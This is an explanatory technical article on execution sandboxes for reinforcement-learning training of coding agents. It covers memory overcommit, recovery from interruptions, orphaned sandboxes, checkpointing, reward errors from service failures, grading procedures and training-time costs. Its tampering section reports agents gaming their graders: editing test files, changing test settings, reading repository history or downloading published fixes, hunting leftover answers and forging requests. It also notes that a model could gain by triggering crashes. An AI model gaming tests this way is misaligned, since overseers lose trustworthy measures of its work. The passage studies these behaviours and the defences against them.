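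The TenonAgent system deletes idle sandboxes when memory runs short and rebuilds them from saved files when the next command arrives. It also delays commands it predicts will need a lot of memory. Every task succeeded, even in bursts whose combined peak demand was 8.6 times the machine's memory. On a container machine with 8 gigabytes of memory, a batch of reinforcement-learning rollouts took 11.8 minutes instead of 28.2. With twice the memory and cores, the times were nearly equal, at 9.3 and 9.6 minutes.

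TenonAgent can delete a sandbox only if saved files contain everything the task needs. It can't do this when the task depends on a running database or a long-lived shell, so the method would not work for sandboxes like Sandman's, which keep one shell open for the whole rollout.

### DeepSeek's remedies

MicroVMs waste memory in two ways. When a guest reads a file from its virtual disk, the host's kernel and the guest's kernel may each keep a copy in memory in case a program needs it again. If 800 guests read the same file, the machine can end up with 801 copies. When a program in the guest exits, the guest's kernel marks the program's memory as free but doesn't return it to the host.

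DeepSeek removes the duplicate copies with a virtual device that lets guests read the host's copy directly. In a test with a real training workload, this lowered peak memory use by 40.2%, but peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%. Each guest also needs memory equal to 1/64 of the device's size to keep track of it. A 128-gigabyte disk would require 2 gigabytes, which is a microVM's entire share of memory when 800 run on one host. DeepSeek therefore uses the device only for read-only base images and toolkits.

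For the larger writable disks, a monitor inside the guest finds file data that no program has used for some time and drops it from memory. The guest then reports its free memory to the host, which takes it back. This lowered cumulative memory use over the test by 21.2% but hardly changed peak use.

Overcommitted processors are a problem for tasks with strict deadlines, such as games with a time limit per move. Many processor cores run two threads at once, and the threads compete for the core's arithmetic units. When other work took up half of a machine's capacity, each step of a chess task took 45.2% longer. Giving the other work the lowest priority improved this by at most 3.4%, because low-priority programs could still run on the second thread of the same core. DeepSeek then also kept unrelated low-priority work off any core that was running an urgent task, which reduced the added delay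 to 17.3%.

The remaining delay comes mainly from lower clock speeds and competition for memory bandwidth and cache. Huang and colleagues consider it tolerable, but it can still change a result. A program that normally takes 9 seconds would take about 10.6 and exceed a 10-second limit.

### Amazon's choice not to overcommit

Sandman reserves all the CPU and memory that a sandbox may use. In a sample of 198, sandboxes used on average 10.5% of the CPU and 1.9% of the memory requested for them. For a typical sandbox with 8 gibibytes, 1.9% is about 156 mebibytes. Under Amazon's rule, one of DeepSeek's 1.6-terabyte machines could hold fewer than 200 such sandboxes.

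In return, one rollout's tests can't use up the memory that another rollout needs. A sandbox that averages 156 mebibytes may also briefly need several gibibytes while it compiles a library.

DeepSeek could not follow the same rule with the machines it has. Its platform unit of about 160 machines runs up to 380,000 sandboxes at once. If each reserved the 4 gigabytes in Huang and colleagues' example request, they would need about 1.5 petabytes of memory, six times what the machines have. A smaller laboratory could overcommit CPU but not memory, because a CPU shortage slows a program down, while a memory shortage can kill it. It could limit this to rollouts and reserve the full CPU request for grading, so that other busy sandboxes on the same machine don't turn a pass into a timeout.

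### When the GPU job is interrupted

At DeepSeek, a more urgent job can take the GPUs from a training run at any time. The sandboxes survive because they run on other machines. But in earlier versions, the agent loop, which passes commands to the sandbox and results back to the model, ran on the GPU machines and stopped with the training run.

After a restart, the loop could be behind its sandbox. For example, the trainer's saved state might end after the ninth command when the sandbox has already run a tenth. Running the tenth again could apply its changes twice, which is also why Sandman doesn't resend commands that time out.

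*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the first solution, a log of every command and its result. If the loop restarts after ten commands, the service returns their logged results without running them again, and the eleventh is the first to run. This works only if the model issues the same commands as before. That is easier to ensure because DeepSeek also logs every token as the model generates it, so an interrupted answer can continue from its last token.

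Generating unfinished answers again from the beginning would distort training, although it would be simpler. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each minute, an answer that takes 10 minutes has a 90% chance of finishing undisturbed, while one that takes an hour has a 55% chance. Short answers would be overrepresented among the finished ones, and the model would learn to write shorter answers.

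DeepSeek moved the agent loop off the GPU machines in V4.1. Each rollout now has one sandbox for the coding agent and its tools, and a separate container that manages it. Together they hold the rollout's complete state, so a restarted GPU job can reconnect and continue without replaying the log. Huang and colleagues say this simplifies recovery, but their experiments don't measure the effect.

An interruption can still leave thousands of sandboxes waiting. At 150 megabytes each, 32,000 of them would hold 4.8 terabytes. DeepSeek's training software therefore pauses all the sandboxes of an interrupted job:

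- For a container, the service freezes the processes and moves much of their memory to disk. To resume, it starts loading the memory back and unfreezes the processes.
- For a microVM, the service saves the memory and processor state in a snapshot and ends the virtual machine's process. To resume, it starts a new process from the snapshot.

Any new request to a paused sandbox resumes it automatically.

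Pausing might also save memory during ordinary waits. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 sessions of coding agents in everyday use and found that most idle periods lasted between 1 and 10 minutes. It proposes adding a "waiting" state between running and finished, so a service can reclaim resources and restore them shortly before the agent continues. But many of those agents were waiting for a person. In training, the next command may arrive within seconds, so pausing between commands is worthwhile only if resuming is very fast.

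A separate state for paused sandboxes also lets the service exempt them from the idle timeout. The example request from DeepSeek sets this timeout to 300 seconds, after which the service may remove the sandbox. If the timeout also applied to paused sandboxes, an interruption of more than five minutes would destroy the rollouts that pausing is meant to save.

### Sandboxes that outlive their callers

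Some sandboxes are idle because the trainer is no longer tracking them. Suppose a trainer's request for a sandbox times out after two minutes and the trainer requests another. If the cluster accepted the first request and was only slow, it creates both sandboxes, but the trainer uses only one. The unused one still reserves cores and memory, which leaves less room for later requests and can cause more timeouts.

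Yan and colleagues saw this in a stress test at Amazon. The job created 13,516 rollout sandboxes, and its manager deleted 7,612. The other 5,904 remained until the job ended, when Kubernetes's garbage collection automatically removed them because their owner no longer existed. At most 1,723 of them could have been in use, so at least 4,181 were surplus. The team estimates that the incident wasted at most about 1,350 GPU-hours.

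Sandman now handles three ways in which a sandbox can outlive its caller:

- **The caller gives up during creation.** Sandman lets the creation finish, then deletes the late sandbox or keeps it for another request.
- **The cluster creates the sandbox but reports an error.** Sandman looks for the sandbox by name and deletes it only if it carries the random identifier from Sandman's own request. Without such a check, an alternative version deleted a sandbox belonging to someone else in all 40 trials of a name conflict.
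- **The deletion fails, or its confirmation gets lost.** Sandman repeats the deletion until the cluster confirms it.

As a general rule, whoever creates a sandbox is responsible for it until the cluster confirms its deletion. A caller may stop waiting at any time, but some part of the service must then take over the clean-up.

The team tested the final version 1,000 times on a simulated cluster, with cancellations and errors at 25 different points, and another 25 times on a real cluster. None of the tests left a sandbox without an owner.

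In a comparison of how systems clean up after cancelled requests, each client started creating 300 sandboxes and cancelled many of the requests within ten seconds. Sandman and agent-sandbox left no sandboxes running. OpenSandbox left 191 running after 215 cancellations, and CubeSandbox left 19 running after 19 cancellations.

OpenSandbox deletes sandboxes after a fixed lifetime, but the team had set the lifetime to four hours instead of the default ten minutes. At that setting, 191 forgotten sandboxes use 764 sandbox-hours, compared with about 32 at the default. A short lifetime limits the waste but can end useful work. More than half of DeepSeek's containers live longer than ten minutes, so with the default the trainer would have to keep extending the limit.

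Sandman can still fail to remove abandoned sandboxes. If the process that retries deletions stops, it loses its list of sandboxes to delete. Those sandboxes then remain until the trainer's own pod disappears, which could take days in a long run. Sandman also doesn't search regularly for sandboxes without an owner. A laboratory should add such a search, because the three fixes cover only the failures the team has already found.

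### Using a sandbox again

After grading an attempt, a service can clean the sandbox and use it to grade another attempt at the same task instead of deleting it. A package that the previous attempt installed outside the repository, or a server that it left running, could change the next result. Restoring the repository with `git reset` and `git clean` doesn't remove the package or stop the server.

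When Sandman creates a reusable grading sandbox, it records the state of the repository, installed packages, selected system and home files, environment variables, time zone and running processes. After each grading, it checks the sandbox against this record, then restores whatever has changed or deletes the sandbox. The check typically takes between 0.23 and 0.51 seconds, and Sandman uses each sandbox no more than eight times.

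How often the check rejects a sandbox depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, Sandman needed a fresh sandbox after 8 of 64,199 checks. On SWE-Gym, another task set, it needed one after 593 of 2,505 checks (23.7%), often because running the tests had rebuilt compiled files.

Yan and colleagues also planted leftovers in sandboxes to see whether they would affect later gradings. With the Git commands alone, 64 of 787 gradings gave the wrong result, while checked reuse gave none. The first result is weak evidence about ordinary training, since the team chose the leftovers to cause trouble. The check omits shared memory and some file permissions, and it can't repair a sandbox that was faulty from the start. One such sandbox was reused and produced four wrong scores of zero. Sandman now retires a sandbox if its verdict contradicts an earlier one for the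 same patch and tests.

Reusing sandboxes reduced the number created per grading by 29% compared with a prewarmed pool of single-use sandboxes, but reusable sandboxes sit idle between gradings. In replays of recorded workloads, creating each grading sandbox on demand used the fewest sandbox-hours, so Sandman turns reuse off by default. Reuse makes most sense where sandbox creation is the bottleneck and the tests leave few changes behind.

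### Checkpoint and rollback

A service can also undo changes by saving the sandbox's state beforehand (a checkpoint) and returning to it later (a rollback). Dong and colleagues, whose system DeltaBox can also copy running sandboxes, explain why files and process memory have to be restored together. Restoring only the files may leave a running program with file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk, and restoring only the memory may leave it using files that have changed since the checkpoint.

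DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. In the recorded coding tasks, one step changed on average 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. A checkpoint works as follows:

1. DeltaBox waits until the agent has finished its current action.
2. It makes the file system's current writable layer read-only and puts an empty one on top.
3. It makes a frozen copy of the agent's process, which at first shares its memory with the original.
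4. In the background, it also writes the process state to disk.

To roll back, DeltaBox switches to the old file layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy. A checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds but adds no waiting, because it happens while the model is generating text. A rollback takes 1.86 milliseconds, or 9.29 if DeltaBox has removed the frozen copy and has to use the one on disk. A rollback took E2B 425 milliseconds and CubeSandbox 644. Copying the files back and rerunning all the earlier commands took about 14 seconds.

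These savings matter most in tree search, where an agent tries several continuations from the same point. The recorded searches averaged 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 rollbacks each. Those operations would take about 40 seconds in total with E2B, while DeltaBox's rollbacks take about 0.05 seconds. Some reinforcement-learning methods also branch from the middle of a rollout, and DeltaBox can start up to 64 branches from one state in 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. Ordinary GRPO rollouts start only once, so saving half a second makes little difference to a 17-minute rollout.

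DeltaBox can also take a checkpoint before running tests and roll back afterwards, which removes the temporary files and caches that the tests create. Unlike Sandman's check, this doesn't require a list of everything a test might change. But DeltaBox saves only the files in the task's repository, so changes elsewhere in the sandbox can survive a rollback. It also can't undo changes to remote systems, such as writes to an outside database.

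DeltaBox's speed comes partly from weaker isolation. All the branches of a task run in one microVM and share its kernel, so a command that crashes the kernel ends all of them, up to 64 at once. E2B and CubeSandbox usually give each branch its own virtual machine. Frozen copies also use memory. Without limits, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can cap the number of copies and delete those the search can no longer reach, but a service already short of memory for idle sandboxes would still have to budget memory for the copies.

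## Keeping service failures and tampering out of the reward

If a sandbox disappears during grading, the trainer has no verdict for that rollout, but the training algorithm still needs a reward. The simplest option is to assign zero, the same reward a wrong program gets, but the update then makes the policy model less likely to repeat what it did, even if its program was correct. *iCoder-27B* (2026), a report on training an industrial coding model, lists this among the problems in its own training, where infrastructure failure "was being learned as policy failure".

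The execution service helps score the model's answers, and it fails often enough to matter. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes an audit of early rollouts that found at least one failure caused by the sandbox in about 16% of them. Adjusting the learning algorithm's settings had not been enough to improve the rewards. Du and colleagues excluded between 2.4% and 7.1% of rollouts from training, depending on the coding agent, because of timeouts and set-up failures. They made eight attempts at each task, so if these failures were independent, between 18% and 45% of tasks would have at least one failed attempt.

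### The effect of one false zero

In GRPO and related algorithms, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of 8 attempts are correct, so that the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. A correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and a wrong one has −1. Now suppose the service loses one of the correct attempts and the trainer scores it as zero. The group has three ones and five zeros, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.484. The lost attempt gets

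(0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 ≈ −0.77

instead of +1, so the update discourages a correct program exactly as much as the wrong ones. The error also changes the other seven advantages. The three remaining correct attempts rise to +1.29, and the penalty for the wrong ones shrinks from −1 to −0.77.

How much damage a false zero does depends on the rest of the group:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage the lost attempt should have | Advantage after a false zero |
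|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | 0 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | −2.65 |

In the last row, the model solves the task every time, so the group should have no effect on training. But if one run is lost and scored as a failure, training strongly penalizes a correct answer. Groups in which every attempt succeeds become more common as the model improves. Du and colleagues found that the share of tasks solved in all eight attempts rose between the first and last pass through the data for all three of their coding agents.

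A false pass does the most damage when every attempt in the group is wrong. If the service reports one of eight wrong attempts as passing, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. Sandman's older daemon could report a failed command as successful, which could cause a false pass wherever a grader relied on the exit status alone.

### When the whole group fails together

In *Code-A1*, the trainer retries a failed request up to five times with a 60-second pause, while a separate script checks the sandbox server every 30 seconds and restarts it if necessary. Samples that still have no result get a reward of zero. The paper argues that this is harmless because samples in the same group share the same reward, which makes their advantage zero.

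That is correct if the whole group fails. The standard deviation of eight zeros is also zero, but implementations add a small constant to it (10⁻⁶ in Du and colleagues' version) to avoid dividing by zero. Whole-group failures are fairly likely in Code-A1's system because it sends all the programs of a training step to the sandbox in one request, so one failed request can waste the entire step.

The argument no longer holds when only some of a group's attempts get a verdict. Even Code-A1's combined script prints each result as it goes, so a fault partway through could leave a group partly graded. In services that grade each attempt separately, partial failures are the normal case. If 7.1% of attempts fail independently, the chance that all eight in a group fail is less than one in a billion.

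### Retrying, dropping and resampling

The alternatives to a zero are to retry the run, to drop the attempt from its group, or to draw a new attempt. Applied to the same example, in which the service loses one of four correct attempts out of eight, they give these advantages:

| Policy | Lost attempt | Other correct attempts | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry, with success | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
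| Drop before computing the mean | No effect | +1.15 | −0.87 |
| Score zero, then exclude from the update | No effect | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Score zero | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

When a service failure interrupts grading, retrying is the best choice. The trainer still has the finished program or patch, so rerunning the tests is enough to recover the correct advantages.

If the retries also fail, the trainer can drop the attempt, but it has to do so before computing the mean and standard deviation. Otherwise, a false zero remains in the group's statistics. In the third row of the table, this makes the advantages of the seven remaining attempts add up to +0.77 instead of zero, so the update favours this group's attempts for no good reason. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a paper on training agents for long interactive tasks, removes failed rollouts before computing the statistics for this reason.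 *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) also leaves removed samples out of the statistics, and drops the whole group if fewer than two samples remain. *SWE-Master* (2026), which describes training for software engineering, excludes tasks from both the reward computation and the update when their containers fail to start.

Resampling keeps the group at full size. The trainer that Yan and colleagues use with Sandman first retries failures it identifies as infrastructure failures, then samples a new attempt if there is still no verdict. A new attempt takes much longer than a second test run, since a whole rollout averaged about 15 minutes in Du and colleagues' measurements.

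Dropping and resampling both work best when failures are unrelated to what the model did. Long rollouts have more time to fail, so the surviving ones are shorter on average. DeepSeek avoids the same distortion by continuing interrupted answers instead of restarting them.

This problem is worse when lost runs score zero. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning with collective rewards, warns that these false zeros correlate with the model's behaviour, so they bias learning as well as adding noise. For example, suppose one method solves a task 60% of the time but uses so much memory that an overcrowded machine loses 20% of its runs. Another method succeeds 50% of the time and loses none. If lost runs score zero, the first method appears to succeed only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the time, and training favours the worse method. If the service lost 20% of all runs regardless of method,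 the apparent rates would be 48% and 40%, and training would still favour the better method. Dropping the lost runs would restore the true rates in both cases, as long as correct and incorrect runs were equally likely to be lost.

False zeros distort evaluations too. Du and colleagues compared four training runs that started from the same model, so their initial test scores should have been nearly equal. The scores differed by up to 2.4 percentage points because rollouts lost to software failures counted as zero. When the team counted only the tasks that had run, the scores were within 0.8 points of each other. The correction changed individual runs' scores by between 0.6 and 5.2 points. Training improved scores in the paper's main experiments by 5.8 to 9.4 points, so an uncorrected comparison could easily have hidden much of a real gain or shown a gain that did not exist.

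### Telling a service failure from a wrong answer

The memory example is hard to classify because a zero reward may be correct for a program that uses too much memory. The policy model can run arbitrary code, so it can cause every kind of failure that the infrastructure can. Status codes that distinguish time spent queueing from time spent running settle some cases, but many remain ambiguous.

Research teams differ on which timeouts count against the model. *Explore More, Drift Less* scores a timeout as zero if the model wrote an infinite loop. Du and colleagues exclude all rollouts that run out of time, which were the most common failures with Claude Code. The model probably caused some of these timeouts, and excluding them removes a reason for it to work faster. Rollouts that reach a limit on turns or tokens keep their rewards, so the model still has some incentive not to work indefinitely.

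Excluding too many failed attempts from training gives the model an incentive to crash. In the example group, a wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and a dropped attempt has no effect, so a model that can trigger a "service failure" does better by crashing than by answering wrongly. *Explore More, Drift Less* acknowledges that such misattributed failures would make the results too optimistic, and calls it conservative to make the opposite error of scoring a service failure as zero. That is conservative as an estimate of the model's ability, but it still trains the model against correct answers when the service fails on them.

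*iCoder-27B* makes a sensible compromise by retrying only failures on a fixed list, such as missing files or a mismatched compiler that stopped the test software before it evaluated the program. If the problem persists, the trainer marks the attempt as impossible to judge. All other failures count against the program, and a program passes only if the grader receives an explicit pass signal. This prevents most false passes and gives the model little to gain from crashing. However, a new kind of service failure scores zero until somebody adds it to the list. A laboratory should log failures that aren't on the list and look for patterns. If many unrelated tasks start failing on one machine, the machine is probably at fault.

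The trainer should rerun a program only when the verdict is missing, not when a test fails. If an unreliable test passes a wrong program 10% of the time, repeating the test up to three times until it passes raises the program's chance of passing to 27%.

### Service errors during the rollout

Sometimes a service failure causes the model to write an incorrect program, which the grader correctly marks as wrong. In the most severe cases in the KAT-Coder report, a single misalignment in the sandbox left the model with empty results for about the next 40 steps. A model that can't read the output of its commands will probably fail, and regrading its work won't help.

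Yan and colleagues found a similar problem in their file-editing tool. An early version read at most 2,000 lines of a file, so editing a longer file could delete the lines it hadn't read. In a test of this fault, 408 edits deleted 655,315 lines, about 1,600 per edit, and the tool refused another 408. A model could have chosen the right change and still submitted a ruined file. The current tool reads the whole file and checks its length and a hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) before writing. When the test was repeated, it made all 816 edits exactly.

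Outside services can also fail during a rollout. Huang and colleagues note that when a package mirror or gateway is down, agents can fail their tasks, which corrupts the reward signal. If the execution service attaches its error log to the rollout, the trainer can exclude attempts affected by an outage.

### Conditions that change the verdict

Even without a service failure, the same program can pass in one sandbox and fail in another. Yan and colleagues tested this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They graded each task's reference patch, the known correct solution, twice under each of 16 combinations of settings. They varied two kinds of processor limit, the memory limit, outbound network access, the user account, the amount of shared memory, the time zone, and the seed that affects how Python orders some collections.

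Of the 500 reference patches, 481 were stable. Fifteen received different verdicts under different conditions, two failed consistently because of their images, and two had unreliable tests. Of the 15, 11 were the tasks mentioned earlier that need outbound access, and the other four depended on the processor limits. The larger SWE-Gym was slightly worse, with verdicts that depended on the conditions for 115 of 2,401 tasks, or 4.8%. The team also found 22 tasks from one project that ran out of memory with 8 gibibytes and passed with 16.

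A fault that affects every sandbox equally, such as a task that can't pass under gVisor, mainly wastes computing time. A fault that affects only some sandboxes is worse because identical programs can get different rewards. If a task's tests need the network and only four of eight sandboxes have access, eight identical correct programs will get four advantages of +1 and four of −1.

### Checking answers that have several correct forms

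Even a consistent sandbox can reject correct programs if it compares their output too strictly. Exact comparison with the expected text doesn't work when a problem accepts any valid route through a maze or any number within a millionth of the right answer. Programming contests handle these problems with a special judge, a small program written for one problem that decides whether an output is acceptable.

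Zheng and colleagues, the developers of ScaleBox, used a language model to review 34,757 Python problems, and it classified 14.57% as needing a special judge. About four fifths of these allowed several valid outputs, and the rest involved numerical tolerances. Exact comparison rejected 59.01% of the correct solutions to these problems, equivalent to about 8.6% of the whole collection.

ScaleBox generates the missing judges automatically:

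1. A language model reads the problem and decides whether it needs a judge.
2. If it does, the model writes a program that reads the input, the reference output and the submitted output, and returns a verdict.
3. ScaleBox checks that the judge accepts the reference solution and rejects empty or known wrong outputs. If the judge fails, the model writes another.
4. During training, ScaleBox first tries an exact comparison and runs the judge only if the outputs differ.

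Zheng and colleagues tested four language models as judges on 27 difficult contest problems, with 269 correct and 260 incorrect submissions. The judges accepted 90.0% to 96.3% of the correct submissions and 11.5% to 15.8% of the incorrect ones. They would therefore remove most false zeros, but they would also add false passes, which are rare with exact comparison. A lenient judge could be worse than a strict one on a hard problem, where a single false pass can get the largest advantage in its group.

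In the training experiments, the judges nevertheless helped. Zheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without them, then measured the percentage of problems it solved on the first attempt in two versions of LiveCodeBench:

| Training problems | Checking | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 25.09 | 27.21 |
| 1,200 that need a judge | Exact comparison | 27.24 | 27.94 |
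| 1,200 that need a judge | Special judges | 33.15 | 32.35 |
| 26,000 mixed | Exact comparison | 37.19 | 34.12 |
| 26,000 mixed | Special judges | 38.17 | 36.03 |

The gain of almost six points in the small set is close to a best case, because the team selected problems whose reference solutions fail exact comparison. In the more realistic mixed set, which has about 2,800 problems that need a judge, the gains were 0.98 and 1.91 points. The paper reports one score for each setting, so differences this small could be partly due to chance.

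### A procedure for grading

The grading method that Yan and colleagues now use at Amazon covers most of these problems. It starts before training, with a preflight check of every task under the job's own settings. The reference patch must pass twice and an empty patch must fail twice, each time in a fresh sandbox. Each finished rollout then goes through these steps:

1. The trainer extracts the model's changes as a patch and leaves out files that configure the tests.
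2. The service creates a fresh sandbox from the same image and restores the official tests.
3. The probe that tests outbound access also compares the sandbox's processor and memory limits, user account, time limit and time zone with the declared values.
4. The grader applies the patch. If it doesn't fit, the grader undoes any edits that were already in the image and tries again.
5. The tests run. Failed tests, and patches that still don't fit, score zero.
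6. If an infrastructure failure prevents a verdict, the trainer retries and then resamples.

In a trial with 640 gradings, 165 needed step 4. All 165 came from six tasks whose images contained edited files. Without this second try, the patches in those gradings would all have scored zero, although 72 of the 168 rollouts on these six tasks were correct.

The probe in step 3 also found that a sandbox's memory limit did not match its declared 8 or 16 gibibytes in 116 of 7,514 stored readings. The probe can't verify a setting that nobody declared, so someone still has to work out which conditions matter.

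In the preflight check, testing the empty patch is as important as testing the reference. Two tasks in SWE-bench Verified accepted the empty patch, so their official tests pass even if the model does nothing. Amazon had trained on both before the check existed. In its largest campaign, better tests showed that 19% to 23% of the passes on these two tasks were wrong, though these made up less than 0.4% of all the verdicts used. Du and colleagues found a more direct version of the problem in about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, where the grader mistakenly applied the reference solution.

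Preflight takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task, or 30 to 70 sandbox-hours for 500 tasks. Preflight misses some faults. If unreliable tests let the reference pass 90% of the time, the reference will still pass twice in a row 81% of the time. The check also uses stored patches, so it doesn't test whether the trainer extracts the model's changes correctly. Removing rejected tasks also changes the mix of tasks in the training set.

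### Tampering

A model can also get a false pass by interfering with the grading or by finding the answer instead of working it out. It doesn't need to plan this, because if one of many attempts happens to pass because of a changed test, training makes similar attempts more likely. The incentive is strongest on the hardest tasks, where a dishonest attempt may be the only one that passes. Its advantage is then the maximum possible, which is +2.65 in a group of eight and +3.87 in a group of 16.

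Several laboratories have seen such behaviour. An earlier agent at Amazon bypassed tests by changing their settings. The DeepSeek models described earlier looked for leftover answers and tried to forge requests. Before installing defences, Du and colleagues measured how often agents took several shortcuts. Agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases, read the repository's history (which may contain the fix) in 4.6% to 20.5%, and downloaded the published fix in 1.9%. Developers often read a project's history or add tests as part of ordinary programming, so these figures probably overstate deliberate cheating.

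Tampering can affect rewards much less than the number of attempts suggests. Yan and colleagues searched 72,496 different patches from Amazon's campaigns for changes to test settings. They found such changes in only ten of the passing rollouts used for training, and none had altered the verdict. The search left out many of the runs in the two largest campaigns, so it doesn't rule out successful tampering.

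Fresh grading sandboxes and restored tests protect well against interference with grading, but they don't help if the model has copied the answer, since a copied solution passes even when the tests are intact. The answer therefore has to be out of the model's reach during the rollout. Du and colleagues hide the repository's history until grading and withhold the tests. The network rules, file permissions and image clean-up described earlier serve the same purpose.

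Huang and colleagues say that DeepSeek's access controls "address only part of the problem", and that checking the final output can't reliably show whether the agent solved the task as intended. DeepSeek therefore also monitors what its agents do and adds restrictions as new behaviour appears. Many of the faults *Avalon-M1* lists were first found in rollouts rather than code reviews, which supports this approach. A laboratory should regularly read a sample of passing rollouts, especially from tasks whose pass rate has jumped.

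Defences can also produce false zeros. A rule that gives zero to every rollout with an edited test file would punish a model for adding a useful test. Du and colleagues' grader avoids this by undoing the edits to test files and grading the rest of the patch normally. *Avalon-M1* warns that stricter controls sometimes block legitimate work, and recommends that automatic warnings during a rollout be informational only and that people be able to review any block later.

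## Measuring the service's effect on training time and cost

A slow execution service doesn't always slow training. If a sandbox takes six seconds longer to start while the trainer is busy with other rollouts, the run may finish at the same time anyway, but if all the GPUs are waiting for that one rollout, each sits idle for six extra seconds. Before paying for faster sandboxes, a laboratory should measure how often its training waits for them.

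### Synchronous and asynchronous training

In synchronous training, a delay to the slowest rollout delays the whole step. Dong and colleagues give a formula for the share of a step during which the GPUs are working, if the trainer creates all its sandboxes first:

share = (generation + training) ÷ (sandbox creation + generation + training)

With 20 seconds for creation, 300 for generation and 80 for training, the GPUs work 95% of the time.

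Asynchronous training can hide a delay, because the learner (the part of the trainer that updates the weights) doesn't wait for every rollout. But Yan and colleagues point out that a rollout waiting for a sandbox still occupies one of a limited number of slots. If a rollout takes 900 seconds, adding 6 seconds to each one lowers the rate at which they finish by about 0.7%, which slows training only if the learner is short of data.

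The learner often waits for data. In three of Amazon's training campaigns, it spent 65% to 78% of its time waiting. Du and colleagues measured 41% with one coding agent and 66% with another. In an experiment in *PEARL* (2026), a paper on scheduling this kind of training, rollouts took 81.8% of the total time even though they had four times as many GPUs as the updates.

Switching to asynchronous training can save far more time than using a faster sandbox. In 7.5 hours, Du and colleagues completed seven asynchronous steps but three synchronous ones. The synchronous run used slower GPUs for its updates. After correcting for this, the team estimated 1.0 hour per asynchronous step and 1.9 hours per synchronous step. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports a speed-up of about two times over a version in which generation and updates take turns on the same GPUs. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model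 for coding and other agent tasks, cites idle GPUs during long rollouts as the reason for asynchronous training. According to *InfiX-V1*, the InfiX project pauses unfinished rollouts at a safe point, stops their clocks, and resumes them after the update.

### Tracing a wait to the rollout that ended it

The easiest measurement is the average time a rollout spends in each phase. Du and colleagues measured 3,699 rollouts and found that the agent's own work, including its tool calls, took 91.3% of the time, sandbox set-up took 2.3%, and tests took 3.9%. In *Dockerless* (2026), which compares ways of scoring programs, rollouts averaged 2,308 seconds and scoring added between 41 and 180 seconds.

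Averages like these don't show what the learner was waiting for, so the service could matter even though they suggest it hardly does. In Du and colleagues' data, the median test run took 4 seconds, but the slowest 1% took more than 15 minutes. A few rollouts with test runs that slow barely change the average, but they could cause many of the waits.

Yan and colleagues instead traced each wait to its cause:

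1. Record when the learner starts waiting for data and when it continues.
2. Find the rollout whose completion ended the wait.
3. Split that rollout's time into model generation, waiting for a sandbox, tool calls, waiting for a grading sandbox, and tests. If an earlier attempt failed and the trainer had to repeat it, include the failed attempt.
4. Count only the parts that overlap with the wait.
5. Add up each phase over all the waits and divide by the total step time.

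Suppose the learner waits from second 100 to second 160. The rollout that ends the wait generates text until second 130, gets a grading sandbox at second 136, and finishes its tests at second 160. The learner therefore spends 30 seconds waiting for generation, 6 for the sandbox and 24 for the tests. A rollout that finished before second 100 adds nothing to this wait, even if it took 40 seconds to get its sandbox.

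This requires only timestamps from the trainer and the service, as long as both use the same clock and label each event with its rollout.

### Amazon's results

The team traced 3,734 learner steps from one production campaign and three controlled experiments. Waiting for rollout sandboxes accounted for at most 0.9% of step time. Grading took more:

| Training runs | Waiting for grading sandboxes | Running tests |
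|---|---|---|
| Production campaign, up to two test suites | 6.8% | 37.9% |
| Prewarming experiment, sandboxes on demand | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| Prewarming experiment, prewarmed sandboxes | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Six-pair experiment, sandboxes on demand | 4.5% | 8.4% |
| Six-pair experiment, small pool with reuse | 13.3% | 7.6% |

Delays in grading sandboxes probably slow training more than delays in rollout sandboxes. A delay at the start of a 15-minute rollout can overlap with other work, but by the time the rollout reaches grading, the learner may already be waiting for its reward.

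In the runs that created sandboxes on demand, instant sandbox startup would have reduced the traced waits by less than 8% of step time. Yan and colleagues warn that these shares don't predict speed-ups. When one rollout finishes sooner, the learner may still have to wait for another, although faster sandboxes also free places for new rollouts.

The tests are the better target for optimization. They took 8% to 11% of step time with one test suite and 38% in the campaign that used up to two. The share reached 56.5% in runs from that campaign that also repeated the tests just before the update. Removing the second suite could let through wrong programs that the first one passes, so a laboratory could first try running the tests in parallel or giving the grading sandboxes more cores.

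### Paired training runs

The most direct way to measure an improvement is to train twice, with and without it. Yan and colleagues did this in their three pairs of prewarming runs, running both members of each pair on the cluster at the same time. The prewarmed runs typically waited six seconds less for a grading sandbox and reached step 24 in 9.4% less time.

However, in two of the pairs most of that lead came from a first step that was about 400 seconds shorter, far more than prewarming could have saved. From the second step on, steps with prewarming were 8.7 seconds shorter on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21.0 seconds longer. A normal step took about 161 seconds, so the interval runs from a 24% reduction in step time to a 13% increase. The learner's computation, which sandboxes don't directly affect, was also about 20 seconds shorter in the prewarmed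 runs.

Prewarming may have helped a little, but three pairs of runs were enough to reliably detect only a change of about 39 seconds or more per step. Detecting a six-second change would probably take dozens of pairs. Prewarming also had limited room to help. In the runs without it, the learner didn't wait at all in 41% of steps, and generation was stopped for 25% of the time because finished rollouts were piling up.

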